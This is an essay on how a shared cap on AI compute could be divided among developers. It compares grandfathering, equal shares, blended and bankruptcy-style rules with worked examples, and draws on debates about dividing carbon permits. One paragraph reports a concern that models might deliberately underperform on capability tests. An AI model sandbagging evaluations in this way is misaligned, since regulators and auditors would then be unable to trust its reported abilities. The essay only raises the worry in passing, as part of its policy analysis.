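# How to divide a shared limit on AI compute among developers, and whether past scale should set the shares

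## What a shared limit on AI compute would divide, and among whom

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. The most capable systems, called frontier models, need a great deal of it, so limiting compute could slow their development. The limit could be a shared cap, a fixed total that all the covered developers together may use in a period such as a year. Someone would then have to decide how much of the total each developer gets. The main options are shares in proportion to past use (known as grandfathering), equal shares, larger shares for developers whose work is more urgent or safer, and an auction. The choice matters a great deal to incumbents, the developers that already operate at large scale when the cap begins, because shares based on past use might keep them ahead for as long as the cap lasts.

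Few writers have directly addressed how to divide compute. Most of the evidence comes from carbon markets, fisheries, airport slots and arms treaties, where governments had to divide some other fixed total.

### Why compute

Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines a model's training compute as the total number of operations needed to train it. That total is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. In the paper's example, an Nvidia A100 chip with a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about ten thousand such chips one year.

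Developers also need data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those, so a regulator would struggle to ration them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name four properties that make compute a good point of control. Large-scale AI work needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. A supplier can withhold a physical chip from a buyer. Computing operations can be counted. And a handful of firms dominate several key steps of chip production. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also treats compute as a source of leverage, because frontier research, training and use depend on large amounts of it from one very specific supply chain.

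The compute used to train a model is only a rough guide to its capability. Heim and Koessler base the link on scaling laws, which describe how models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Smaller errors tend to go with greater ability. They also call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, because some large models may be harmless, some small ones may be dangerous, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. Equal shares of a compute cap would therefore not produce equally capable models, since a developer with better algorithms would get more out of the same share.

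Sastry and colleagues introduced the word "allocation" to this debate early, but they used it more broadly than dividing a total, to mean influence over which AI systems are developed, when, and by whom. They listed four ways to use that influence: favouring beneficial AI development, redistributing development across and within countries, changing the overall pace of progress, and pooling effort in a joint megaproject. None of these is a rule for dividing a fixed amount among rivals, though the second and third come close. They also listed "compute caps", under enforcement, but these are physical limits on how many chips an operator can network together, so they would restrict the size of a single cluster but not the total amount of compute. They disagreed among themselves about which mechanisms would be desirable, and they counted the concentration of power among the risks.

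### A threshold, a ceiling and a shared cap

"Limiting compute" can mean three different things. Suppose the industry consists of three developers. In the coming year, Developer A plans four training runs of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, B plans one run of 6 × 10²⁶, and C plans two runs of 0.5 × 10²⁶ each, for a total of 19 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A threshold is an amount of compute above which extra duties apply to a developer or model. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP per run, A and B must take steps such as reporting and testing their models, and C does not have to. All three can still train everything they had planned. The best-known compute rules so far set thresholds. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to notify the government of models above 10²⁶ operations. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model above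 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models to scrutinize more closely, but they think compute alone should generally not determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs.

A ceiling is a maximum size for any single training run, the same for every developer. Under a ceiling of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, B would have to cut its run by a third. A uses twice as much compute as B, but it could keep its four runs unchanged and add two more.

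If the three developers shared a cap of 10 × 10²⁶, their combined plans would exceed it by 9 × 10²⁶, and the cap alone doesn't determine whose plans must shrink. If A goes ahead with three of its four runs, B and C have 1 × 10²⁶ left between them. An inspector can check whether B complies with a threshold or a ceiling by looking at B alone, but under a shared cap the inspector must first know how much of the total belongs to B, so somebody must have divided it. Leaving the compute to whoever uses it first would also divide it, but carelessly.

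One recent proposal fits none of the three neatly. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, suggests that the US government could make each frontier company spend at least, for example, 70 percent of its own compute on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research whose results it publishes. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. This rule doesn't divide compute between companies, but its effect resembles a division by size. If A holds twelve times as much compute as C, A also has twelve times as much for research. Unlike under grandfathering, C can improve its position by buying more chips. The AI Futures Project sees uniformity as an advantage because a government can't use a rule that applies equally to all frontier companies to punish one it dislikes. A scheme that assigns individual shares would lose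 that protection unless a fixed formula set them.

### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no binding shared cap on AI compute appears to exist, and the latest proposals from two of the leading developers do not call for one.

The closest proposal to a shared limit came in September from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked frontier companies in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". According to an analysis of the essay by the law firm Holland & Knight, the things he said companies might jointly limit include the amount of training compute, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. A joint limit on training compute could as easily be a cap on each run as a shared total. US antitrust law may obstruct any such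 agreement.

By the end of November, Amodei's emphasis had shifted. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, the last of which is pacing the frontier. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would rather regulators block models that pass certain capability levels without matching gains in safety than cap computing power, but he proposes no values for those levels. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the fifth principle similarly. It also reports that Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, which restrains only Anthropic and does not divide compute among developers.

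On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Diario TI describes the plan as a set of standards that companies agree among themselves, with no specific role for government. Diario TI also mentions a yardstick based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

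A capability limit holds every developer to the same threshold, and one developer's growth leaves no less room for the others. If these proposals prevail, the problem of dividing compute may never arise. But capability is hard to measure. Heim and Koessler judged it a better guide to risk than compute but still rejected it as a first filter, because regulators can estimate a model's training compute before training starts and can test its abilities only afterwards. The AI Futures Project adds that companies might make their models underperform on the tests, though it expects that auditors could catch this. A compute cap is an obvious fallback if capability tests prove too slow or too easy to game.

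The US government's arrangement with AI companies does not limit how much compute they may use. Reuters reported on a 3 December meeting between the Trump administration's AI task force and the companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic). The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then.

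### What the cap would count

The parties would have to agree on what to divide before they could apply a rule for dividing it. The three most likely candidates are the FLOP that developers use for training in a year, the chips they hold, and the compute they use for AI research.

Yearly training FLOP has the advantage that existing rules already use the unit, but sources disagree about what counts as training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run on a mass of data, while a recital of the EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that the difference was small, since fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning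 after pre-training. Heim and Koessler also thought the exact method of counting was not critical, because the compute behind the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, which made small errors matter little. This is reasonable for a threshold, but under a shared cap, a developer that moves a tenth of its training into an uncounted category gains that tenth over all its rivals, who then have good reason to dispute its accounts.

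Chips are easier to find and count. A cap on chips would have to weight them by speed, since newer chips do more work than older ones. It would also cover the compute companies use to serve their customers, which would make it expensive. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with current Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity.

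A cap on research compute would come closest to slowing the improvement of models without restricting their ordinary use. It is also the hardest of the three to police. The AI Futures Project, whose percentages depend on the same distinction between research and ordinary use, wants auditors with extensive access inside each company. Even then, it expects that a company could disguise research as customer service by asking an outside customer to generate training data on its models and send the data back.

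The choice of unit already favors some companies over others. A company with a large cloud business looks bigger when inspectors count chips than when they count training runs. If past use determines the shares, such a company would want the baseline, the record of past use, to be measured in chips.

The parties must also decide what a share entitles its holder to. A permit is the right to use one unit of compute under the cap. If developers can sell permits, someone other than the first recipient may use the compute. If permits expire each year, a small developer cannot save them for a larger run. Developer C, with permits for 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, could never make a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but it could in the third year if permits carried over. Carryover would also let an incumbent save permits for one enormous run, which is roughly what the cap is meant to prevent. A share can be a fixed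 quantity or a percentage of the cap. When regulators raise the cap, percentage shares grow with it, while fixed shares leave the added compute to be divided separately.

### Who would hold the shares

The claim to a share could belong to states, developers or individual people. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in the United States in 2025 and less than 5 percent in the European Union. If shares went to states according to past use, the United States would therefore get about three-quarters of a world cap. Equal shares per person would give it about 4 percent, in line with its population. Equal shares for each of the 193 members of the United Nations would give it about half a percent, so its share under an equal division would be about eight times larger if the division were among people rather than states.

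If claims to compute belonged to individual people, someone else would in practice have to use them, since almost no individual trains a frontier model. A government could hold its citizens' claims and pass them on to developers, or sell them and distribute the money. If the claims belonged to states, each state would also have to divide its share within the country, and it could use a different principle from the one that set its share.

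If developers hold the claims directly, they start with very unequal shares. Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, by the Carnegie estimate. The cap also needs a minimum size below which developers are exempt, and Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale AI compute out of such controls. The figures are going out of date quickly. The country shares are for 2025, and the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide.

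The country shares also show only where the chips are, not who uses them. The cluster at New Carlisle, Indiana, which appears to contain more computing power than all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined, is a joint project of Amazon and Anthropic. OpenAI has a data centre project in the United Arab Emirates. If it trains a model there, the Emirates could claim the compute as the host, the United States as the developer's home, and OpenAI as the user. The parties would have to choose one of these before drawing up a baseline, or the same compute would appear in two or three records of past use.

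## The allocation rules worked through on one example

Suppose developers A, B, C and D used 50, 30, 15 and 5 units of compute last year, and regulators set a shared cap of 60 units for this year. (These are not the developers from the earlier example.) The four used 100 units in total, so together they have to give up 40. The arithmetic is the same whether units measure FLOP or chips. Assume for now that the developers can't sell permits to each other.

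### Past use, equal shares and blends

Grandfathering cuts everyone by the same percentage:

share = cap × (developer's past use ÷ everyone's past use)

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable permits for the compute that AI companies use to serve customers. Under its grandfathering formula, each company gets its past use multiplied by a factor below one. Here the factor is 60/100 = 0.6, so A, which used 50 units, gets 30, B gets 18, C gets 9 and D gets 3.

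Every developer loses 40 percent of its compute, so A still has ten times as much as D. A's lead in model quality might survive too. Bornstein and Bedi model a system's prediction error as 1/xᵏ, where x is the amount of compute and k is a positive constant. Under that formula, the ratio of D's error to A's depends only on the ratio of their compute, so an equal percentage cut leaves it unchanged. The formula omits differences in algorithms, which might let D catch up.

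A developer with no past use gets nothing from grandfathering. Regulators can make room for newcomers with a new-entrant reserve, a part of the cap that they hold back before dividing the rest:

share = (1 − reserve) × cap × (developer's past use ÷ everyone's past use)

A reserve of 10 percent leaves 54 units for the incumbents. A gets 27, B 16.2, C 8.1 and D 2.7. The reserve doesn't change the ratios between them, but a single newcomer that received all 6 reserved units would have more than twice as much compute as D, which has been in the business for at least a year.

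Equal shares are simpler:

share = cap ÷ number of developers

Each developer gets 15 units. That is three times what D used last year and the same as what C used, while B loses half its compute and A loses 70 percent. D may not have the chips or the money to use 15 units, in which case some of the cap would go unused. The result also depends on what counts as one developer. If A split into two companies, there would be five shares of 12, and A's owners would hold 24 units instead of 15. Under grandfathering, A would gain nothing by splitting, because its past use would be divided too.

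Bornstein and Bedi reject equal shares for AI companies and prefer benchmark allocation, which multiplies a company's output by a standard rate of efficiency. They think it would be unfair to give OpenAI, with its hundreds of millions of users, the same allowance as a small company like Harvey AI, because OpenAI might have to limit how many users it serves. This is a good objection to equal shares of the cap they have in mind, which covers only the compute that serves customers. It is weaker against equal shares of a cap on training, since existing services could keep running.

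Regulators can also mix the two principles. Raupach, Davis and colleagues (2014), in *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions*, did this for the carbon dioxide that the world can still emit within a given limit on warming. Each country's share of the total is

(1 − w) × (its emissions ÷ world emissions) + w × (its population ÷ world population)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. At w = 0 this is grandfathering, and at w = 1 it is equal allocation per person. To apply it to the four developers, replace emissions with past compute use and the population term with 1/4, so that each developer counts the same. A half-and-half blend (w = 0.5) gives A 22.5 units, B 16.5, C 12 and D 9.

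A developer gains from a larger w if it used less than the average, which is 25 units here, so C and D gain. B used just a little more than the average, so its share falls only from 18 to 15 over the whole range of w. A's and D's shares change the most. Going from grandfathering to the half-and-half blend cuts A's share by a quarter but triples D's.

Carbon shows a similar imbalance. When Raupach and colleagues moved from w = 0 to w = 0.5 under a 2 °C limit, the yearly rate at which North America had to cut emissions rose by about 30 percent, and Africa's fell by about 70 percent. They concluded that a blend was the most viable option, partly because dividing by population alone would require North America to cut by more than 15 percent a year. The imbalance should carry over to compute, because a transfer that is a modest loss for a large party is a big gain for a small one. Their judgment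 about viability may not carry over, because it depends on how fast countries can replace power stations, and a developer can stop a training run much faster than that.

### Rules from bankruptcy

The half-and-half blend gives D 9 units, although D used only 5 last year. A bankruptcy court wouldn't do this, because no creditor can collect more than the firm owes it. Economists have a large theory of what they call claims problems, in which several parties have claims on something and there isn't enough to satisfy them all. The theory goes back to O'Neill's *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (1980), which became a journal article in 1982.

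*The allocation of CO2 emissions as a claims problem* (Duro, Giménez-Gómez and Vilella, 2018) sets three conditions for a solution: nobody gets less than zero, nobody gets more than they claim, and the awards add up to the total. If each developer claims what it used last year, grandfathering meets all three conditions, but equal shares of 15 break the second because D claims only 5. Grandfathering is the proportional rule in this theory, and according to *Stable partitions for proportional generalized claims problems* (2023), the proportional rule is the most widely used in practice.

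There are two obvious ways to repair equal division. One is to equalize what the developers receive, up to the amount each claims:

share = the smaller of the claim and m

The number m is the one that makes the shares add up to the cap. We can find it by handing out the 60 units gradually, in equal amounts to every developer that hasn't yet received its full claim. D reaches its claim at 5 units and C at 15. A and B also have 15 each by then, and they split the remaining 10 equally. The shares are therefore 20 for A, 20 for B, 15 for C and 5 for D, with m = 20.

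The other repair is to equalize what the developers lose:

share = claim − m, or zero if that is negative

The developers have to lose 40 units in total. If each lost 10, D would end up with −5. So D loses all 5 of its units, and the other three lose 11.7 each. The four developers end up with 38.3, 18.3, 3.3 and 0.

Equal awards and equal losses both treat the developers equally in some sense, but D keeps everything under equal awards and nothing under equal losses. This is because the same number of units is a larger share of a small developer's past use than of a large one's. Equal awards gives each developer up to 20 units, so C and D get all they claimed and only A and B give anything up. Equal losses takes up to 11.7 units from each developer, so A loses 23 percent of its past use and C loses 78 percent. Equal losses also keeps A's lead over B at 20 units, while grandfathering would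 shrink it to 12 and equal awards would eliminate it.

Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, describe rules like these as duals, because equalizing losses is the same as applying the equal-awards rule to the shortfall. Grandfathering is its own dual, since losing 40 percent is the same as keeping 60 percent. They point out that Maimonides, the twelfth-century jurist, used both kinds of equality. He gave creditors equal awards, but when all the bidders at an auction backed out, he made them share the seller's loss equally. It isn't clear which case a compute cap resembles. A, with 20 or 30 units' worth of idle chips, will naturally see the cap as a loss, while D, which hopes to grow, may see it as a supply to draw on.

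Duro and colleagues applied the rules to carbon. In one of their cases, five regions had projected emissions of 1,853 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the limit was 1,000 billion. Under equal awards, the three regions with the smallest claims (Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, and the formerly communist economies) received their full claims, and Asia and the rich countries received 299 billion tonnes each. Under equal losses, those three regions received nothing, Asia received 591 billion and the rich countries 409 billion. Duro and colleagues considered this result hard to defend ethically. The objection is weaker for compute, because a developer with no permits has to leave the frontier business, while a region with no right to emit may go without power. But a rule that pushes out the smallest developers would further concentrate an already concentrated industry.

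### Guarantees against large losses

In a puzzling passage of the Talmud, a man dies owing three creditors 100, 200 and 300. If his estate is worth 100, the creditors divide it equally. If it is worth 300, they get 50, 100 and 150, in proportion to the debts. If it is worth 200, they get 50, 75 and 75, which is neither equal nor proportional. Aumann and Maschler found a single rule that produces all three divisions.

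Their rule treats half of a claim as a dividing line. If there isn't enough to pay everyone half, the parties get equal awards, but nobody gets more than half of their claim. If there is more than enough, they bear equal losses, but nobody loses more than half. The idea is that people who get less than half write off the debt and are glad of whatever they receive, while people who get more than half think about what they lost. On this view, it is unjust to put creditors on different sides of the line. Equal awards and equal losses, each used alone, both do that to the four developers.

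The cap of 60 is more than half of the 100 units claimed, so the developers share the losses. D and C each lose half of their claims, 2.5 and 7.5 units respectively, and A and B lose 15 each. That leaves A with 35, B with 15, C with 7.5 and D with 2.5. Only A gets more than it would under grandfathering.

The Talmud rule has a serious drawback if regulators expect to tighten the cap, because the new shares depend on which claims they use. Suppose they lower the cap to 40. If they start again from the original claims, the result is 15, 15, 7.5 and 2.5, and A absorbs the entire cut. If they treat the current shares as the new claims, the result is 27.5, 7.5, 3.8 and 1.3, and A absorbs much less of it. The developers would have a reason to fight over which claims to use every time the cap changed. The Talmud rule fails Duro and colleagues' test for this problem, while grandfathering, equal awards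 and equal losses all pass.

Another rule that passes guarantees everyone a minimum. Each developer first gets 5 units, the size of the smallest claim, and then they divide the remaining 40 units in proportion to what they still claim. This gives 27.5, 17.5, 10 and 5. A blend of past use and equality with w = 1/6 gives the same shares, so a fairly small weight on equality is enough to spare D any cut.

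The equal-losses rule is therefore more generous to the largest developer than grandfathering is. Duro and colleagues, citing earlier work, rank four of these rules from most to least favourable to small claimants: equal awards, the guaranteed minimum, the proportional rule and equal losses. A company in A's position might well ask for grandfathering as a compromise.

### Dividing among countries first

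If states hold the claims, the division has two stages. Suppose A and B are in a country with one fifth of the people, and C and D are in a country with the other four fifths. The states could divide the cap by population, and each could then grandfather its own developers:

share = cap × (country's population ÷ total population) × (developer's past use ÷ past use in its country)

The first country gets 12 units, of which A gets 7.5 and B gets 4.5. The second gets 48, of which C gets 36 and D gets 12. C used less than a third as much compute as A last year but now gets almost five times as much. This breaks a standard requirement of bankruptcy theory, set out in *Historical claims problems* (2025), that a party with a larger claim should receive at least as much as a party with a smaller one, and lose at least as much. Supporters of equal allocation per person could reply that the claims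 belong to people and that C is only using their claims.

The result changes if the countries swap the two principles. They first divide the cap by past use, which gives them 48 and 12 units. Each country then divides its units equally among its developers, so A and B get 24 each, and C and D get 6 each.

A developer's share also depends heavily on where it is located. Under the population version, A could raise its share from 7.5 units to 34.3 by moving to the larger country and taking its record of past use with it. The shares of C and D would fall to 10.3 and 3.4. States would need a rule to prevent this.

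Trade would soften these results. C and D together receive 48 units in the population version, although they used only 20 last year. If C and D can sell their surplus, A and B can keep using much of the compute, but they will have to pay for it. Raupach and colleagues make the same point about carbon, where a country's initial quota doesn't determine its final emissions if countries can trade.

### The results side by side

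The last column lists the developers that get more than they would under plain grandfathering.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Who gains |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Past use, before the cap | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 | |
| Grandfathering | 30 | 18 | 9 | 3 | |
| Grandfathering after a 10% reserve | 27 | 16.2 | 8.1 | 2.7 | Newcomers (6 units) |
| Equal shares per developer | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | C, D |
| Half-and-half blend | 22.5 | 16.5 | 12 | 9 | C, D |
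| Equal awards up to each claim | 20 | 20 | 15 | 5 | B, C, D |
| Equal losses | 38.3 | 18.3 | 3.3 | 0 | A, B |
| Talmud rule | 35 | 15 | 7.5 | 2.5 | A |
| Guaranteed minimum | 27.5 | 17.5 | 10 | 5 | C, D |
| Population, then past use | 7.5 | 4.5 | 36 | 12 | C, D |
| Past use, then equal shares | 24 | 24 | 6 | 6 | B, D |

The table has no row for an auction because the result depends on what the developers bid. A different baseline year would change every row except the one for equal shares.

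### Which claims deserve weight

All of these figures rest on the assumption that last year's use is the right measure of a claim. Aumann and Maschler stress that in a bankruptcy every creditor's claim is valid and there isn't enough money to pay them all. But nobody owes a developer the compute it used last year. A can say that it built its data centres lawfully and that its investors relied on being able to use them, while D can say that a head start doesn't entitle anyone to a share of a limit that didn't exist at the time.

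The claims could equally be based on planned use, just as Duro and colleagues used forecasts of future emissions. Suppose D plans to use 50 units this year, and the others claim what they used before. The same proportional formula now gives A and D 20.7 units each, B 12.4 and C 6.2. D's share is almost seven times what it was. But any developer could announce big plans to get a larger share. *The global carbon budget* (Giménez-Gómez, Teixidó-Figueras and Vilella, 2016) assumed that countries would claim as much as they could, so it used a high-emissions scenario.

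They hoped that countries would find it easier to agree on general principles than on shares, and that the principles would then determine a rule. The Talmud rule came out best on their list of principles. Two years later, two of them and Duro used a different list, added measures of equality and stability, and found that equal awards and the guaranteed minimum came out best. If developers know which principles lead to which shares, they will presumably argue about the principles instead.

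Both lists include anonymity, the principle that an award should depend on the size of a claim and not on who makes it. If each developer's claim equals its past compute use, a careful developer and a reckless one that used the same amount must get the same share. Anyone who wants to favour the careful developer has to adjust the claims before applying the formula, or give up anonymity.

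## The case for shares based on past scale

The most natural argument for grandfathering is reliance, since no contract entitles a developer to last year's compute. Developers bought chips, built data centres and signed electricity contracts when no law limited how much compute they could use, and their customers came to depend on the resulting services. In the example of the four developers, equal shares would leave most of A's equipment idle, while D would have to buy more to use its full share. Grandfathering would give no developer more permits than its equipment can use.

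The cuts would hurt developers less if the cap covered only training rather than every chip, because developers could use their training chips to serve paying customers. The AI Futures Project names serving customers and safety research as the two main uses for compute freed by a slowdown. Prices would fall if every developer took on more customers at once, but a busy data centre earns so much that few would sit idle.

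Past use is also easier to document than the alternatives. Developers have invoices, electricity bills and logs of their training runs, while a regulator who wanted to reward safety or social value would have to invent a measure and defend it. The records may be patchy, and developers that expect a baseline may rush to inflate theirs, but the records exist before negotiations start.

### Precedent and blocking power

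When governments create markets in carbon, water or fish, they typically give out the rights based on past use, according to Costello and Grainger in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*. Damon, Cole and colleagues (2019) reviewed legal, economic and political research in *Grandfathering* and found the practice across a broad range of environmental and resource problems. In the European Union's carbon market, member states had to give emitting businesses at least 95 percent of permits for free from 2005 to 2007, and at least 90 percent from 2008 to 2012.

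Grandfathering, or basing shares on past scale, is usually explained by politics. Huber (2019) points out that environmental lawmakers have to deal with existing businesses, which have interests and settled expectations. That is why a new power plant may have to buy its permits at auction while an old one gets them free. Damon and colleagues found that grandfathering is sometimes the only way to get the parties to negotiate, but that it also removes users' incentive to cut back before regulation arrives. Anthropic, for example, has postponed the main training of its next model, which might shrink the baseline used to set its share.

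The political argument doesn't show that large users deserve their shares. Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, compares concessions to large emitters to a deal with the Mafia, which may be better than a bloodbath but which nobody would call fair. The political theorist Carl Knight similarly argues in *What is grandfathering?* (2012) that the need to win over large emitters may justify accepting a bad deal, but not the circumstances that made the deal necessary.

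For compute, the argument is much stronger between countries than within one. No treaty can bind the United States without its consent, and a cap that left it out would miss most of the world's AI compute. A government that caps its own companies doesn't need their agreement, although they can lobby against it or threaten to leave. Even where consent matters, A needs only enough compute to prefer the cap to having no cap, which might be less than its full 30 units if the cap also spares it an expensive race with B.

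### Rights earned through use

Bovens built a moral argument from John Locke's theory of property. Suppose some people fence in plots of unused common land and farm them. They leave enough equally good land for everyone else, and nobody takes more than they can use. Some people end up with large farms, some with small ones and some with none, but the fencing has left nobody worse off. When another fence would start to hurt someone, the community closes the commons, and the existing farmers keep what they have.

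Bovens applies the same reasoning to the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. The first factories used a little of it, harmed nobody and benefited many. Nobody can fence off part of the atmosphere, so the claim takes the form of a quota based on past use, like a fishing quota on a lake. But countries kept increasing their emissions long after the total had become harmful. Bovens therefore protects only the claims they built up before that point, and he wants rich countries to make amends for the emissions they added afterwards.

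Developers bought their compute rather than taking it from a commons, so A's claim to its chips is more secure than any country's claim to the atmosphere. But the owner of a trawler doesn't own the fish, and a cap on compute divides something more like the fish, namely the amount of frontier AI work that regulators think the world can tolerate. A's training runs restrict D's only once regulators limit the total to protect third parties. Bovens also discusses a case like this, in which farming spoils the countryside that people from a nearby city use for recreation. He thinks the city should block new farms and leave the old ones alone. If he is right, Locke's argument can still apply to compute.

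The argument depends on a cut-off date that is hard to set. Bovens admits that he doesn't know when emissions became harmful, and nobody knows when AI training did, or whether it has yet. For compute, a small disagreement about the date would matter a lot. If a developer's use grows fourfold a year, as the compute behind the largest training runs did in the years before 2024, then three-quarters of its use in any year is growth since the year before, so moving the cut-off back by one year would remove most of its claim.

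It is also doubtful that the condition that others have enough, and as good, is met. Manufacturers can make more chips, unlike land, but only a few firms control the key steps of production. When chips are short, A's order may well push D's further down the queue.

Rudolf Schuessler, another philosopher, objects that someone who eats cake quickly doesn't earn a larger slice of what remains. Kamminga (2020), in *The Intrinsic Justifiability of Grandfathering in Climate Politics*, quotes this objection and accepts it against Bovens. The objection depends on the atmosphere's absorptive capacity being practically non-renewable. A yearly compute cap does renew, so the training A did last year uses up none of this year's total. But A still has the models it trained, and if the worry is how capable AI becomes, each generation of models uses up some of the remaining safety margin. In that case, the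 cake is a better comparison than a renewing cap.

Kamminga tries to defend grandfathering by denying that there was already a resource to divide. He argues that oil was nearly useless until people invented drilling and engines, so Western countries created the resource and have a special claim to it. The argument fits compute better than oil, since compute has no natural deposits. But most of the credit would go to the people who designed and manufactured the chips. A developer that bought them has paid its suppliers, and it's hard to see why that should earn it a larger share of a cap.

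Bovens doesn't think the claim lasts forever. He borrows a case from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which every well in a desert dries up except one. The owner may have a right to keep the last well and charge high prices if it survived because of the owner's careful work, but not if it survived by luck. Bovens adds that credit for good work fades as the well passes to heirs, so shares of emissions should start unequal and steadily converge. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a claim based on investing in them should fade much sooner than a claim to land.

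### The cost of adjusting

Knight doubts that use can create rights, because people who come later find nothing left to acquire and so never get the same rights as the first users. A company founded after the cap starts would be in this position. In *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (Knight, 2013), he defends a weaker claim: past use is one reason for a larger share, which other reasons can outweigh. It is a reason because heavy users would have to cut more to reach an equal share. In his example, two equally rich parties, High and Low, emit 10 and 5 tonnes and must cut their total to 10. Equal shares would require High to give up 5 tonnes and Low none. Knight suggests 6 tonnes for High and 4 for Low, so that High gives up 4 tonnes and Low gives up 1. Strict grandfathering would give High 6.7 tonnes, so his split is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.4 on equal shares and 0.6 on grandfathering.

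Knight would give a poor third party, Poor, more than either High or Low. He supposes that High might get 4 tonnes to Poor's 6, while Low in the same position would get 3 to Poor's 7. High's past emissions still raise its share, but not enough to outweigh Poor's greater need. He thinks past use matters most among parties that are about equally rich, such as Australia and Germany, which emitted 18.2 and 9 tonnes per person. He proposes 8 and 4 tonnes for them and gives the German cut as 44 percent. But going from 9 to 4 is a cut of 56 percent, the same as Australia's, so in this case his moderate version gives almost the same result as strict grandfathering.

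Knight argues that utilitarians should accept this, and so should most people who care about equality or about the worst off, because all of them care how painful a change is for people. An argument based on pain is harder to apply to compute, because a company doesn't suffer. Its users, workers and investors may, but not in proportion to the number of chips. A 40 percent cut may be easier to absorb for a large developer with many lines of business than for a small one that would miss its only training run. Knight's argument works best for the compute that serves customers. For training, it supports a claim by A only to the extent that slower improvement would hurt someone.

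Schuessler argues for leniency toward heavy users for a different reason: they had bad luck. In *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering* (Schuessler, 2017), he describes the citizens of industrial countries in 1990 as having to change their way of life through no fault of their own. He thinks relatively affluent people in this position should get time to adapt, but not compensation. They could make successive proportional cuts from their level in a reference year.

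For compute, this supports a gradual move from grandfathering to equal shares. With the cap at 60 units, regulators could make the change in four yearly steps. A's share would fall from 30 to 26.25, 22.5, 18.75 and finally 15, while D's would rise from 3 to 6, 9, 12 and 15. A would have time to find other uses for its chips, and D would have time to buy more.

The argument applies only to developers that couldn't have foreseen the cap. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, and in September the head of Anthropic called for limits on the rate of progress. A developer that orders chips now can't claim to be surprised if a cap follows. The philosopher Axel Gosseries, whose view Knight discusses, similarly rejects grandfathering for carbon emissions after 1995. According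 to E-International Relations' *Legitimate Expectations about Stranded Fossil Fuel Reserves*, defences of grandfathering have been overwhelmingly rejected, and an emerging approach focuses instead on which expectations were legitimate. On that approach, a developer has a better claim for a data centre it finished in 2023 than for one it announced last month.

### Rewarding those who created the problem

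The philosopher Simon Caney is the best-known critic of grandfathering. In a 2009 article that Kamminga quotes, Caney objects that grandfathering would keep developing countries in poverty, and that it rewards people for the behaviour that caused the problem when they ought to bear the burden of it.

The objection about poverty applies to compute mainly between countries. Bovens compares emission rights to licences on a lake where only existing boat owners get them. He sees little wrong with the lake rule, because people without a licence can take up another hobby, whereas a country without emission rights misses out in every part of life. A company that can't get into frontier AI is more like the person without a licence. A country with few developers of its own might be in either position, depending on whether it can buy good AI services from abroad.

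A developer can answer the objection about rewards by saying that using compute isn't in itself a harm. Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming, whatever activity emitted it, but compute used to find a new drug may endanger no one. This is a good answer for compute that serves customers or trains modest models. It is much weaker for frontier training, since governments would adopt the cap because they thought there was too much of that training. The largest developers contributed most to the excess, even if each of their training runs was lawful and harmless.

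The answer also only removes a reason to give large developers less, so they would still need the argument from reliance or one of the others to justify getting more.

Gosseries says that men who lose unfair privileges at work can't ask women to compensate them. In reply, Knight agrees but thinks that the men who lose most might still ask for help from the men who lose least. Applied to compute, this would let incumbents divide their part of the cap by past scale, but it would give them no claim on a reserve for newcomers.

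### Past scale under other names

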